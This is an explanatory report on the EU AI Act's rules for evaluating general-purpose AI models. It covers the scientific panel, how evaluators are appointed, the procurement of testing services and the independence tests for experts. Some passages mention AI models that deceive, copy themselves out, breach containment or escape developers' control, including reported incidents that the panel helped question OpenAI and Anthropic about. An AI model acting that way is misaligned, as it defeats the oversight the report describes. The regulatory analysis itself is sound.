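# Independent experts and the scientific panel evaluating general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

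## What the AI Act asks of general-purpose models and who enforces it

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it covers AI systems, the finished products that people and companies use. One chapter covers the general-purpose models that many of those products are built on, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand access to such a model and test it, using its own staff or outside experts it appoints. The Act also provides for a scientific panel, a standing body of independent experts, currently 60, who advise the Commission and can warn it about particular models.

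### Which models count

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page includes the full definition. Large language models are the standard case, and the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

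Nobody can measure "significant generality" directly, so the European Commission uses a rule of thumb. According to its page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total over a training run roughly measures how much computing went into the model. The figure comes from Commission guidelines of July 2025, which are easier to revise than the Act. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a smaller or more efficient variant still counts if the larger model behind it met the test.

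The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model does not automatically take on all of a provider's obligations. Under the same FAQ, the duties also apply to models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for third parties or affect the rights of people in the Union. Andrš (2026) concludes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model kept in-house is out of scope.

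### How a model comes to pose systemic risk

A smaller group of general-purpose models has heavier duties because these models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under Article 3, this risk is tied to the models' "high-impact capabilities" and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies make with it. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act describe systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

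The European Commission's *Article 51*, part of its consolidated text of the Act as at 27 July 2026, sets out two ways to classify a general-purpose model as having systemic risk, and neither requires the model to have caused harm. The first applies if the model has high-impact capabilities, judged by technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the figure for counting as general-purpose. The second applies if the Commission designates the model by decision because its capabilities or impact are equivalent under criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that the scientific panel votes to send.

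Training compute is only a proxy for capability, and the Act allows for mistakes in both directions. A capable model below the compute threshold can still be designated as posing systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge reports that, under the guidelines, a provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none.

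The threshold itself is the weaker point, because 10^25 is a fixed number while "the most advanced models at any given time" are a changing group. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's page on the obligations now describes the threshold as under review. To change it, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period.

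The threshold matters for outside evaluation because the Commission may evaluate a model on two grounds, and one of them, investigating systemic risks, applies only to models in this class. Setting the threshold too low gives evaluators more models than they can examine, while setting it too high leaves the Commission to designate models case by case.

### What providers must do

*Article 53* (European Commission) requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, with exemptions for some open-source models. *Article 55* (Future of Life Institute) adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and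 mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider therefore tests such a model first, and any Commission evaluation is additional.

Providers can show compliance through the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that neither follows the code nor complies with a harmonised European standard must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses. EduVerse's *General-purpose AI models* includes this rule in its consolidated text.

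### Who enforces the rules

Four bodies have a part in this, and only the AI Office can impose anything on a provider.

- The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and in law its acts are the Commission's.
- The European Artificial Intelligence Board consists of representatives of the member states, and the AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model.
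- The Advisory Forum, which has 174 members according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026), brings in views from academia, civil society and industry.
- The scientific panel consists of 60 experts who serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms and advise the AI Office and national authorities, as the Commission describes on its page *AI Scientific Panel*.

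The Commission appointed the Forum and the panel on the same day. Companies may sit in the Forum, whose members include small firms and startups, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). But panel members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.

National authorities supervise many AI systems, but only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With tens of models heading past the threshold, a unit of that size could clearly use outside testers.

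### Panel members, appointed experts and external evaluators

The word "expert" covers people with quite different jobs under these rules.

Panel members have an advisory role and may not take instructions from anyone. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 68* lists their tasks, which include alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks, helping to develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating capabilities, and advising on the classification of models. Members also support national market surveillance authorities, which police products on the market, when those authorities ask. As part of this work, the special meeting of 9 October 2026 covered incidents in which developers lost control of models, as well as technical developments in monitoring models and in recursive self-improvement, where AI helps to build better AI.

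Article 92(2) of the Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model on its behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Proceedings Regulation, sets out how it does so. Organisations as well as individuals can evidently be appointed, since the regulation's independence checks cover an expert's ownership, governance and personnel. Experts are appointed for a particular evaluation, while panel members serve a fixed term whether or not the Commission orders any evaluation.

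Providers also engage external evaluators to test their models, as the Code of Practice envisages. These evaluators have no mandate from the Commission, and their findings help providers meet their own duties. The same laboratory could do similar technical work for a provider or for the Commission, but the Commission's legal powers would back its access to the model only when it works for the Commission.

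Under Article 92, the AI Office and experts whom the Commission appoints carry out evaluations. The scientific panel as a body does not test models. Testing is not among its tasks listed in Article 68, although the list is introduced with "in particular" and so is not strictly closed. A panel member who takes part in testing does so as an expert under a separate appointment.

Article 68(4) bans members of the scientific panel from taking instructions when they carry out the panel's tasks. Testing a model on the Commission's behalf is not one of those tasks, so the ban, as worded, does not apply to a member conducting an evaluation. The member must still be independent from providers, because Article 92(2) applies the panel's criteria to every appointed expert.

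### The governing texts and their dates

Two Commission regulations set out the procedure for using the powers in the Act. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454, the Panel Regulation, governs the scientific panel, and the Proceedings Regulation governs evaluations and any proceedings that may end in a fine.

- 13 June 2024: the European Parliament and the Council adopt the Act, which enters into force on 1 August.
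- 7 March 2025: the Commission adopts the Panel Regulation.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 1 June 2026: the Commission appoints the scientific panel and the Advisory Forum.
- 27 July 2026: the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, enters into force.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin, as reported by Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
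- 10 August 2026: the Proceedings Regulation enters into force, a date that the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) confirms.

Providers thus had legal duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. The panel was in place only two months before the enforcement powers took effect, almost fifteen months after the Commission had adopted the rules for it. For eight days in August, the Commission had the power to appoint evaluators, but its rules for selecting them were not yet in force.

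### What the July 2026 amendment changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the core provisions on outside evaluation of models. Article 68 on the panel, Article 78 on confidentiality, and Articles 90 to 93 on qualified alerts, requests for information, evaluations and corrective measures remain as they were in 2024. The European Commission's *Article 92* would flag any amended passage, and it contains no flags.

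Article 75, which concerns AI systems, changed substantially. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The new wording extends this to systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, and to systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. There are exceptions, including systems related to regulated products such as medical devices. New Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office powers over the systems it supervises, including on-site inspections and fines.

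Under Article 75a(7), one of the new provisions, the AI Office may appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help it supervise AI systems, and may also borrow experts from national authorities with their agreement. These experts are separate from those appointed under Article 92. Article 75a(7) does not mention the panel's criteria, and the Proceedings Regulation does not cover these appointments. The Commission has drafted a separate implementing regulation for proceedings over AI systems, on which the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model could therefore face one set of experts examining the model and another examining the chatbot, under different rules.

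The amendment also made smaller changes. Member states that call on panel members may now have to pay them at the rate that applies to the Commission. The Commission no longer needs an implementing act to approve a code of practice and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. A new paragraph in Article 64 entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the sum to the annual EU budget negotiations.

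## How the experts are selected

The Commission selected the members of the scientific panel through a public competition in 2025, subject to nationality quotas. It appoints evaluators to test models on its behalf under separate rules, using any of three procedures, none of which has a quota. One procedure lets it appoint panel members directly, so the 2025 competition also determined whom it can assign to evaluate a model at short notice.

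### The 2025 call for the panel

The European Commission accepted applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, plus professional experience and "proven scientific impact" in research on AI or its effects. Candidates also had to show that they were independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, which ruled out a provider's employees and contractors.

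Applicants applied in their own name, without needing a government nomination. They had to submit a statement of motivation of up to two pages, a CV and a declaration of interests, and an incomplete declaration meant rejection. They could add a statement vouching for their expertise from a public authority of an EU member state, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Applications could be in any official EU language, but the panel works in English.

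Each candidate had to substantiate expertise in at least one of eight fields:

- evaluating what models can do, tend to do and cause, for example through benchmarks, adversarial testing and "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with working without it;
- methods of risk assessment, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use;
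- technical safeguards and good practice, such as safety training, filters, watermarks on AI-generated content and plans for responding to incidents;
- risks from misuse and deployment, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, harmful manipulation, discrimination and risks to fundamental rights;
- cyber offence, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws or running attacks autonomously;
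- providers' own security, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) and the possibility of a model copying itself out;
- emergent risks that originate in the models, such as deceptive behaviour, failures of containment and recursive self-improvement;
- measuring the computing power that goes into training, and verifying what providers claim about it.

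All eight fields concern general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Panel Regulation, is broader and mentions expertise in "applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality". The Commission said it chose the narrower focus because the rules on general-purpose models were about to apply. That made sense in 2025, but the panel also has to help national authorities police AI systems. The postponed duties on high-risk systems start in December 2027, about six months before the current members' terms end. An authority with a question about recruitment software would then turn to people the Commission chose mainly for their knowledge of large models. Some of them will be able to help, since the eight fields include discrimination and fundamental rights, but the call did not seek expertise in particular sectors.

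The AI Office ran the selection. Its staff analysed the applications and checked public information such as publications, particularly for conflicts of interest, according to the privacy statement attached to the European Commission's call. The European Artificial Intelligence Board had a say in the number of members but no formal role in picking them. The AI Office therefore chose the people who advise it and can send it warnings. The Act gives the Commission this job, so the arrangement is not irregular, but it makes the panel's independence from the Commission depend much more on how members behave in office than on how they were chosen.

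The Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026, almost a year after opening the call for applications and eight and a half months after it closed.

Candidates who met the criteria but did not get a seat went onto a reserve list, which is valid for the panel's current term. If a member resigns, or the Commission dismisses one who no longer meets the conditions, the Commission appoints a replacement from this list for the rest of the term. It can open a new call if nobody on the list is suitable. When choosing a replacement, it must aim to keep the panel's mix of expertise, nationality and gender. The privacy statement provides for publishing the names, CVs and declarations of the people appointed, but for those in reserve, only their "inclusion" on the list.

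### What the quotas produced

Under Article 3 of the Panel Regulation, the panel can have no more than 60 members. The Commission chose to fill all 60 places after consulting the Board. The Commission must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU and EEA state, and nationals of those states must make up at least four-fifths of the panel.

One seat for each of the 27 EU member states and the three other EEA states takes up 30 of the 60 seats. The four-fifths minimum reserves another 18 for the same group of countries, leaving at most 12 for the rest of the world.

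Of the 60 members on the European Commission's published list, 49 are nationals of EU or EEA states, one more than the four-fifths rule requires, and 11 come from elsewhere.

| Members per country | Countries | Total members |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| Two | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| One | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | 16 |
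| Outside the EU and EEA | Canada, United Kingdom, United States (two each); Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine (one each) | 11 |

Liechtenstein is the only state in the group without a member. The regulation allows this if no qualified candidate applied from the country, or if the Commission could not otherwise cover the necessary fields of expertise. The Commission's list does not include a reason, but a lack of qualified applicants seems more likely because the country has only about 40,000 people.

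It is less clear whether the same exceptions could justify a fourth member from one country. Under Article 3(4), they apply to both the minimum and the maximum, but according to recital 4, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, the limit of three applies "in any event". The Commission did not have to settle this, since no country has more than three members.

Switzerland belongs to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, but is outside the EEA, so its one member counts towards the 12 outside places. In announcing the call, the European Commission described the rule more loosely, as 80% from "the EU or EFTA Member States". The panel meets the 80% requirement on either reading, with 49 members if Switzerland is excluded and 50 if it is included.

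The quotas give the panel some standing with national governments. Every EU state has at least one national on the panel, whose members its authorities can call on for help, and a government will find it harder to dismiss the panel's advice as the view of a few large countries. The quotas also give small research communities a seat they might not have won in an open ranking.

These limits meant that the Commission could not simply take the 60 strongest applicants. Seven countries reached the limit of three, so a fourth excellent candidate from Germany or France could only be placed on the reserve list. The limit on outsiders probably matters more. Most developers of the most advanced models are in the United States and China, and much of the experience of testing such models is in the United States and Britain, yet all these countries had to share 12 places with the rest of the world. The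 Commission filled 11 of the 12, one of them with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, among the best-known researchers in the field. The limit therefore did not strictly prevent one more outside appointment, although the Commission may have kept the last place free for later replacements.

The quotas also exclude less expertise than the numbers suggest, because they count nationality, not place of work. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, a German research institute, announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin. The Commission lists them as nationals of Egypt, Ukraine and China, so they take up three of the outside places despite their links to a German institute. Conversely, a Swede or a Lithuanian who had spent a whole career at an American laboratory would count as European. The Commission can therefore bring in experience from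 abroad through EU nationals who work there, though this may not give the panel the geographical balance that the rule was meant to secure.

The rule on gender is much weaker. The Commission must ensure balance only "to the extent possible", and the only concrete instruction is to prefer the underrepresented gender when two candidates are equally qualified. This is presumably rare, since candidates compete across eight fields and some 40 possible nationalities.

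Most members work in universities, and the rest come from organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. The European Commission said their combined experience covers frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact.

### Chair, terms and pay

The Commission can renew members' two-year terms, with no stated limit on how often. The panel recommends a chair and a vice-chair from among its members by simple majority (at least 31 votes when all 60 seats are full), and the Commission appoints them. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, still described them as nominated. Both posts run for the same two years as the panel and can be renewed only once. The Commission must consult the chair before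 assigning members to tasks.

Under Article 9 of the Panel Regulation, the Commission pays members only for leading a task as rapporteur or assisting as a contributor, and only if the AI Office requested the task. The regulation sets no rate and refers to the Commission's general financial rules. Within the annual budget, members who attend meetings get back their travel costs and, if the panel's secretariat considers it appropriate, their subsistence costs. The AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

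Members may also work on their own initiative, including by preparing a qualified alert about a model, but Article 9 provides no fee for that. A member who spent several weeks gathering evidence that a model is dangerous would be unpaid, while a colleague advising on benchmarks at the AI Office's request would receive a fee. Many members have university salaries and may not mind. Still, the rule makes it easier for the panel to answer the AI Office's questions than to raise its own, although raising them is much of the reason for having an independent panel. The call also made considerable demands on members' time, saying they should attend meetings "systematically", do preparatory work and comment on drafts.

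### The AI Office's own evaluators

The Commission needs people beyond the panel because its own testing staff is small. Stan reported in July 2026 that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave a slightly higher figure in reply to a Polish member of the European Parliament. She said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of that unit have a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity.

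The two counts may reflect different dates or different ways of deciding who belongs to the unit. By either count, the team is small for its work. The Commission wants to test for risks in five areas, including cyber offence and loss of control. If 36 people were divided evenly, each area would have about seven, with no one set aside for management, incident monitoring or correspondence with providers.

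The European Commission estimated in *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) that it would have about 40 contract posts for enforcing the Act over the course of 2027. Applications closed on 8 September 2026. The posts are for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, and only the technology specialists would run evaluations. A first contract lasts one year and can be extended up to a total of six years. The recruitment depends on the 2027 budget, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel it.

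Applicants for these posts must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second, and they must pass the EU's standard test for contract staff before the Commission can hire them. A model-testing specialist with only British or American citizenship cannot apply, but could sit on the panel or test a model as an appointed expert, since neither role requires EU citizenship. Outside appointments give the Commission more evaluators and access to people it could not recruit through this call.

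### Three routes to an appointment

Article 92 of the Act leaves the procedure for choosing appointed experts to an implementing regulation. Article 4 of the Proceedings Regulation now allows the Commission to choose them through an open call, direct appointment from the panel, or procurement. In each case, the expert must meet the criteria for panel members, which are relevant expertise, independence from providers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

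By default, the Commission publishes a call for expressions of interest with its own selection criteria and appoints experts from among those who respond. It may also use a call to set up a standing list, from which it can pick experts without any further selection procedure. Anyone can apply, including people and laboratories unknown to the Commission, and a list lets the Commission compare applicants before it faces an urgent case. Article 4 sets no maximum size, expiry date or nationality quota for the list. It also does not require the Commission to publish the names on the list, whereas the names of panel members must be public.

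The drawback is that a first call takes time. The panel's call took nearly a year from opening to appointment. A call for evaluators should be faster because it has no quotas or fixed number of seats to fill, but the Commission would still have to design criteria, check independence and assess whether each candidate can keep sensitive material secure. If the Commission waits until it wants to test a particular model, the developer may have released a successor by the time the experts are ready.

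By early December 2026, almost four months after the regulation entered into force, the Commission does not appear to have published a call for a standing list. Recent calls with similar names serve other purposes. The Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a provider with access like that of its staff. An earlier workshop covered the qualifications of external evaluators whom providers engage, and the Commission expressly excluded the requirements for the panel and for experts it may appoint itself in the invitation. A laboratory that wants to test models for the Commission therefore apparently has only the Act's general criteria to go by.

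Appointing a panel member directly avoids the delay of a new call, because the member was already selected through one and the Commission has their CV and declaration of interests on file. This is the quickest choice for a narrow question that one or two specialists can answer, such as whether a provider's own test results support its conclusions.

Appointing panel members suits larger jobs less well. They serve as individuals, and a test of a model's ability to assist with a biological weapon or a cyberattack may need a team, specialised software, secure computers and weeks of full-time work. The Commission could appoint several members together, but it cannot use this route to engage the institute or company that employs them. It also cannot use the route for people on the panel's reserve list, because Article 4(2) covers only "members of the scientific panel". A qualified candidate excluded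 by the limit of three nationals would have to come in through an open call or a tender, or wait for a seat to fall vacant.

The Commission ordinarily buys services through procurement. Article 4(3) refers to Article 167 of the EU's Financial Regulation, which lists the permitted procedures, from tenders open to all to negotiated contracts. This route suits organisations best. A contract can specify the tests, deadlines and security conditions, and a bidder can bring a team and use subcontractors for expertise it lacks. Competition on price and quality also gives the Commission some evidence that it is paying a fair rate, since Articles 3 and 4 of the Proceedings Regulation give no guidance on fair rates.

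Tenders are also slow, though a framework the Commission already has in place can shorten the wait for later jobs. They favour bodies that know how to write a bid and can afford to lose one. A small university group with a rare skill may never apply. An open call with a standing list would be more likely to reach it.

Organisations can probably apply through the open call too, because Article 4(1) does not limit it to individuals. Article 4 also does not prevent the Commission from combining routes, for example by appointing a panel member to judge the design of a test and hiring a contractor to run it.

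### When a panel member tests a model

A panel member who tests a model for the Commission stays on the panel, and the two roles can conflict. Under Article 7(4) of the Panel Regulation, before appointing a member as an evaluator, the Commission must assess whether the appointment could affect the member's ability to carry out a current panel task independently, impartially and objectively. If it concludes that the effect could be negative, it must release the member from the task and, in consultation with the chair, give the task to another member.

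Suppose a panel member is the rapporteur for advice on whether a model poses systemic risk, and the Commission then appoints that member to test the model. The member would be working with confidential material that the rest of the panel has not seen and would have an interest in defending their own test results, so the Commission would probably give the advice to someone else. It would have much less reason to take away the member's work on a general benchmark unconnected to the model's provider. A member is released only from the conflicting task.

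Under Article 7(4), the Commission makes the assessment, and the chair is involved only in reassigning the task. The provision covers only tasks that the member already has, although the Commission must also consider possible conflicts of interest whenever it assigns new ones. It does not cover voting, so it would not stop a member who is testing a model from voting on whether the panel should send a qualified alert about it, though the panel's own rules of procedure might.

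Article 7(4) also protects the panel's work from being influenced by an evaluation, but not the evaluation from being influenced by the panel's work. A member who had argued within the panel that a model was dangerous could then test that model for the Commission. The separate check on appointed experts in the Proceedings Regulation focuses on ties to providers and earlier evaluations for the Commission, so a strong prior opinion would not obviously disqualify anyone. A provider would have reason to object to an evaluator who had already reached a verdict. But a specialist who has followed a model closely may be the person best able to test it, and excluding everyone with an opinion would rule out much of the available expertise.

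The panel's 60 members cover eight fields, and some specialize in only one. If the Commission assigned three or four of the panel's cyber specialists to a single evaluation and released them from related panel work, the panel could be short of cyber expertise during the evaluation.

### The evaluation work already bought

The Commission began buying evaluators' services before it had rules for appointing them. In 2025 it put out a tender for help with testing general-purpose models. *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, a Commission document, links the tender to the Commission's powers to monitor providers, evaluate models and order corrective measures.

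Published figures for the tender's value differ slightly. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put it at €9.08 million when the AI Office was about to launch the tender. The formal notice followed in July 2025. A copy on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), lists an estimated value of €9.33 million and a deadline of 25 August. With either figure, the six lots average about €1.5 million each.

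Five of the lots each cover one type of systemic risk, and their contractors have much the same tasks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could occur and what thresholds should cause concern. They adapt public tests to this framework and build new ones that stay private to the Commission. They write a standard procedure and a reporting template, brief the Commission regularly on new models and incidents, and carry out complex evaluations on demand, such as adversarial testing and uplift studies. The sixth lot covers software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing models on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with tools.

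The private tests may turn out to be the most useful purchase. A provider that knows the questions in advance can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then no longer measures what it should. The Commission can give its own unpublished tests to any expert it appoints later, so even a panel member working alone would not have to start from nothing.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research organisation, announced on 2 February 2026 that it would lead the lot on CBRN risks for three years (FAR.AI Staff, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). SecureBio (2026), which will develop the consortium's biological evaluations, described the work as its second major government contract of this kind, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consultancy Technopolis Group announced that the AI Office had selected it to work on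 sociotechnical risks, which corresponds to the fifth lot. Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice.

| Lot | Subject | Contractors, from their own announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risks | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp |
| 2 | Cyber offence | – |
| 3 | Loss of control | – |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as subcontractor for adversarial testing |
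| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group with collaborators |
| 6 | Interface for testing agents | – |

These announcements do not name the leaders of lots 2, 3, 4 and 6. FAR.AI's place on two lots suggests that the pool of qualified organisations is small. That could make it difficult for the Commission to find evaluators with no recent ties to any provider, since companies that develop models draw on the same pool.

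A contractor under the tender becomes an appointed expert under Article 92(2) only when the Commission appoints it to evaluate a particular model. Without an appointment, it can still write threat models, build benchmarks and test any publicly available model, because this work does not use the Commission's powers over providers. The tender documents predate the Proceedings Regulation, but they refer to Article 92 and include evaluations on demand. Article 4(3) of the regulation requires only that an appointment follow a procurement procedure under the Financial Regulation, so the Commission could argue that the 2025 tender meets this condition and that it may appoint these contractors without a new tender. It would still have to check each contractor's independence and security for the evaluation in question.

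No appointment of an expert to evaluate a model for the Commission is visible so far. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November 2026 members discussed the scope of their first work, including work on evaluations, but it does not mention a member or contractor testing a model on the Commission's behalf. The Commission intends to increase the supply of evaluators. In its July 2026 plan on AI and cybersecurity, it promised to help establish an "EU evaluation capacity" that would strengthen independent assessment of AI and support the AI Office as a regulator (European Commission, 2026).

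## Checking independence and conflicts of interest

Panel members and appointed experts must be independent of providers, but neither Article 68 nor Article 92 of the Act defines independence. The Commission set two different tests for it in separate regulations adopted sixteen months apart.

In November 2026 the European Commission reported that the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment. Any panel member who had worked for either company would have been helping to question a former employer.

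Independence matters more if an evaluation leads to a fine, because the provider can ask the EU courts to annul the fine, and an evaluator's ties would be an obvious ground. In a 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) warned that providers would win such challenges if the panel was not objectively impartial. It cited the March 2024 judgment in *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, a case that a drug company had won on this ground.

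### The two tests

Under Article 10 of the Panel Regulation, a panel member may not, at any time during the two-year term, be an employee of a provider, or have a contract with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The 2025 call for applications applied the ban from the day of application and left out the quoted words, so on a literal reading any contract with any provider made a candidate ineligible.

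Nobody can apply the ban on contracts with providers literally, because anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has such a contract. The ban also covers providers of AI systems, who far outnumber developers of large models. A university that builds a tutoring chatbot and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, and most panel members work in universities. The regulation's qualifying words keep the test workable, but the Commission must decide which contracts "could affect" a member, and Article 10 gives no guidance on that.

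The test for appointed experts is in Article 3(1) of the Proceedings Regulation. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence from providers, it must "take into account":

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
- any earlier appointment to evaluate models for the Commission;
- any contract that the expert has had with a provider, whether or not that provider made the model under evaluation, going back 12 months or more before the evaluation.

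The expert must then remain independent for the whole appointment.

The item on earlier appointments is odd, because having worked for the Commission does not show whether an expert has ties to a provider. Article 3(1) leaves open whether such work counts against an evaluator, who may depend on the Commission for income and so have a reason to confirm its suspicions, or in the evaluator's favour, because the Commission has already vetted them.

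The panel test is therefore a fixed ban on a few kinds of tie, while the expert test is a longer list of factors, none of which is decisive alone. The Commission must "take into account" these factors as evidence of independence, but independence itself is a condition of appointment under Article 92(2). The Commission would break the law by appointing someone who plainly depended on a provider, however carefully it had considered the factors. It has wide discretion in borderline cases.

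A panel member whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model has to pass both tests, so someone could properly serve on the panel for two years and still be unsuitable to evaluate a particular company's model.

### What each test catches and misses

The 2025 call's declaration form for candidates covers many more ties than Article 10 prohibits. The table compares the form with the two tests.

| Tie to a provider | Panel test | Test for appointed experts | Panel declaration form |
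|---|---|---|---|
| Past job | Not covered | Covered for at least the last 12 months | Past five years |
| Shares | Not covered | Covered only if they count as "shared ownership" | Current holdings above €10,000, or 5% of the votes, in any one company |
| Research grant | Covered if the member has a contract with the provider | Covered if the expert has a contract, and perhaps as shared resources | Past five years, including grants to the member's institution |
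| Free computing credits | Covered if the member has a contract | Covered if the expert has a contract, and perhaps as shared resources | Past five years, as non-monetary support |
| Advisory seat | Covered if there is a contract | Covered if there is a contract, and perhaps as shared governance | Past five years, paid or unpaid |
| Later job | Not covered | Not covered | Only if it is already coming up |

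Shares are the most surprising omission from the panel test. A member could own €200,000 of a provider's stock without being its employee or having a contract that obviously falls under Article 10. The only safeguard is the conflict check that follows the declaration. Stock may well be the largest remaining tie for former laboratory employees, since AI companies commonly pay staff partly in equity. The form covers "current investments", including stocks and shares, but it is unclear whether an option to buy shares later counts. A careful applicant would mention such an option under the last question, which covers anything else that could seem to undermine independence.

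Neither regulation restricts what an expert does after evaluating a model. A university researcher could test a model in spring and join its developer in autumn. The main concern is that hoping for such a job could bias the test, since a harsh report might reduce the researcher's chance of an offer.

Money can also reach an expert indirectly, through a donor with a stake in a provider. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the United Nations' own AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. Neither EU test mentions donors. The declaration form might reveal such a tie, because it asks about support from any body "with an interest in the field of activity" of the panel, including non-profit organisations, but only if the member thinks the donor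 has such an interest.

### Declarations of interest

Article 10(3) of the Panel Regulation requires members to declare any interest that may compromise their independence, or that others may reasonably perceive as compromising it. They must also declare relevant circumstances of close family members, whom the declaration form defines as spouses or registered partners, children and parents. Siblings are outside this definition, but the last question on the form would cover a brother who runs a laboratory's policy team.

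The form also asks about patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect, and about positions that candidates have defended. Candidates must list any expert testimony they gave for an organisation in a legislative or court process about AI in the past five years. The Commission can therefore see which members have a public record of advocacy, which the expert test does not cover.

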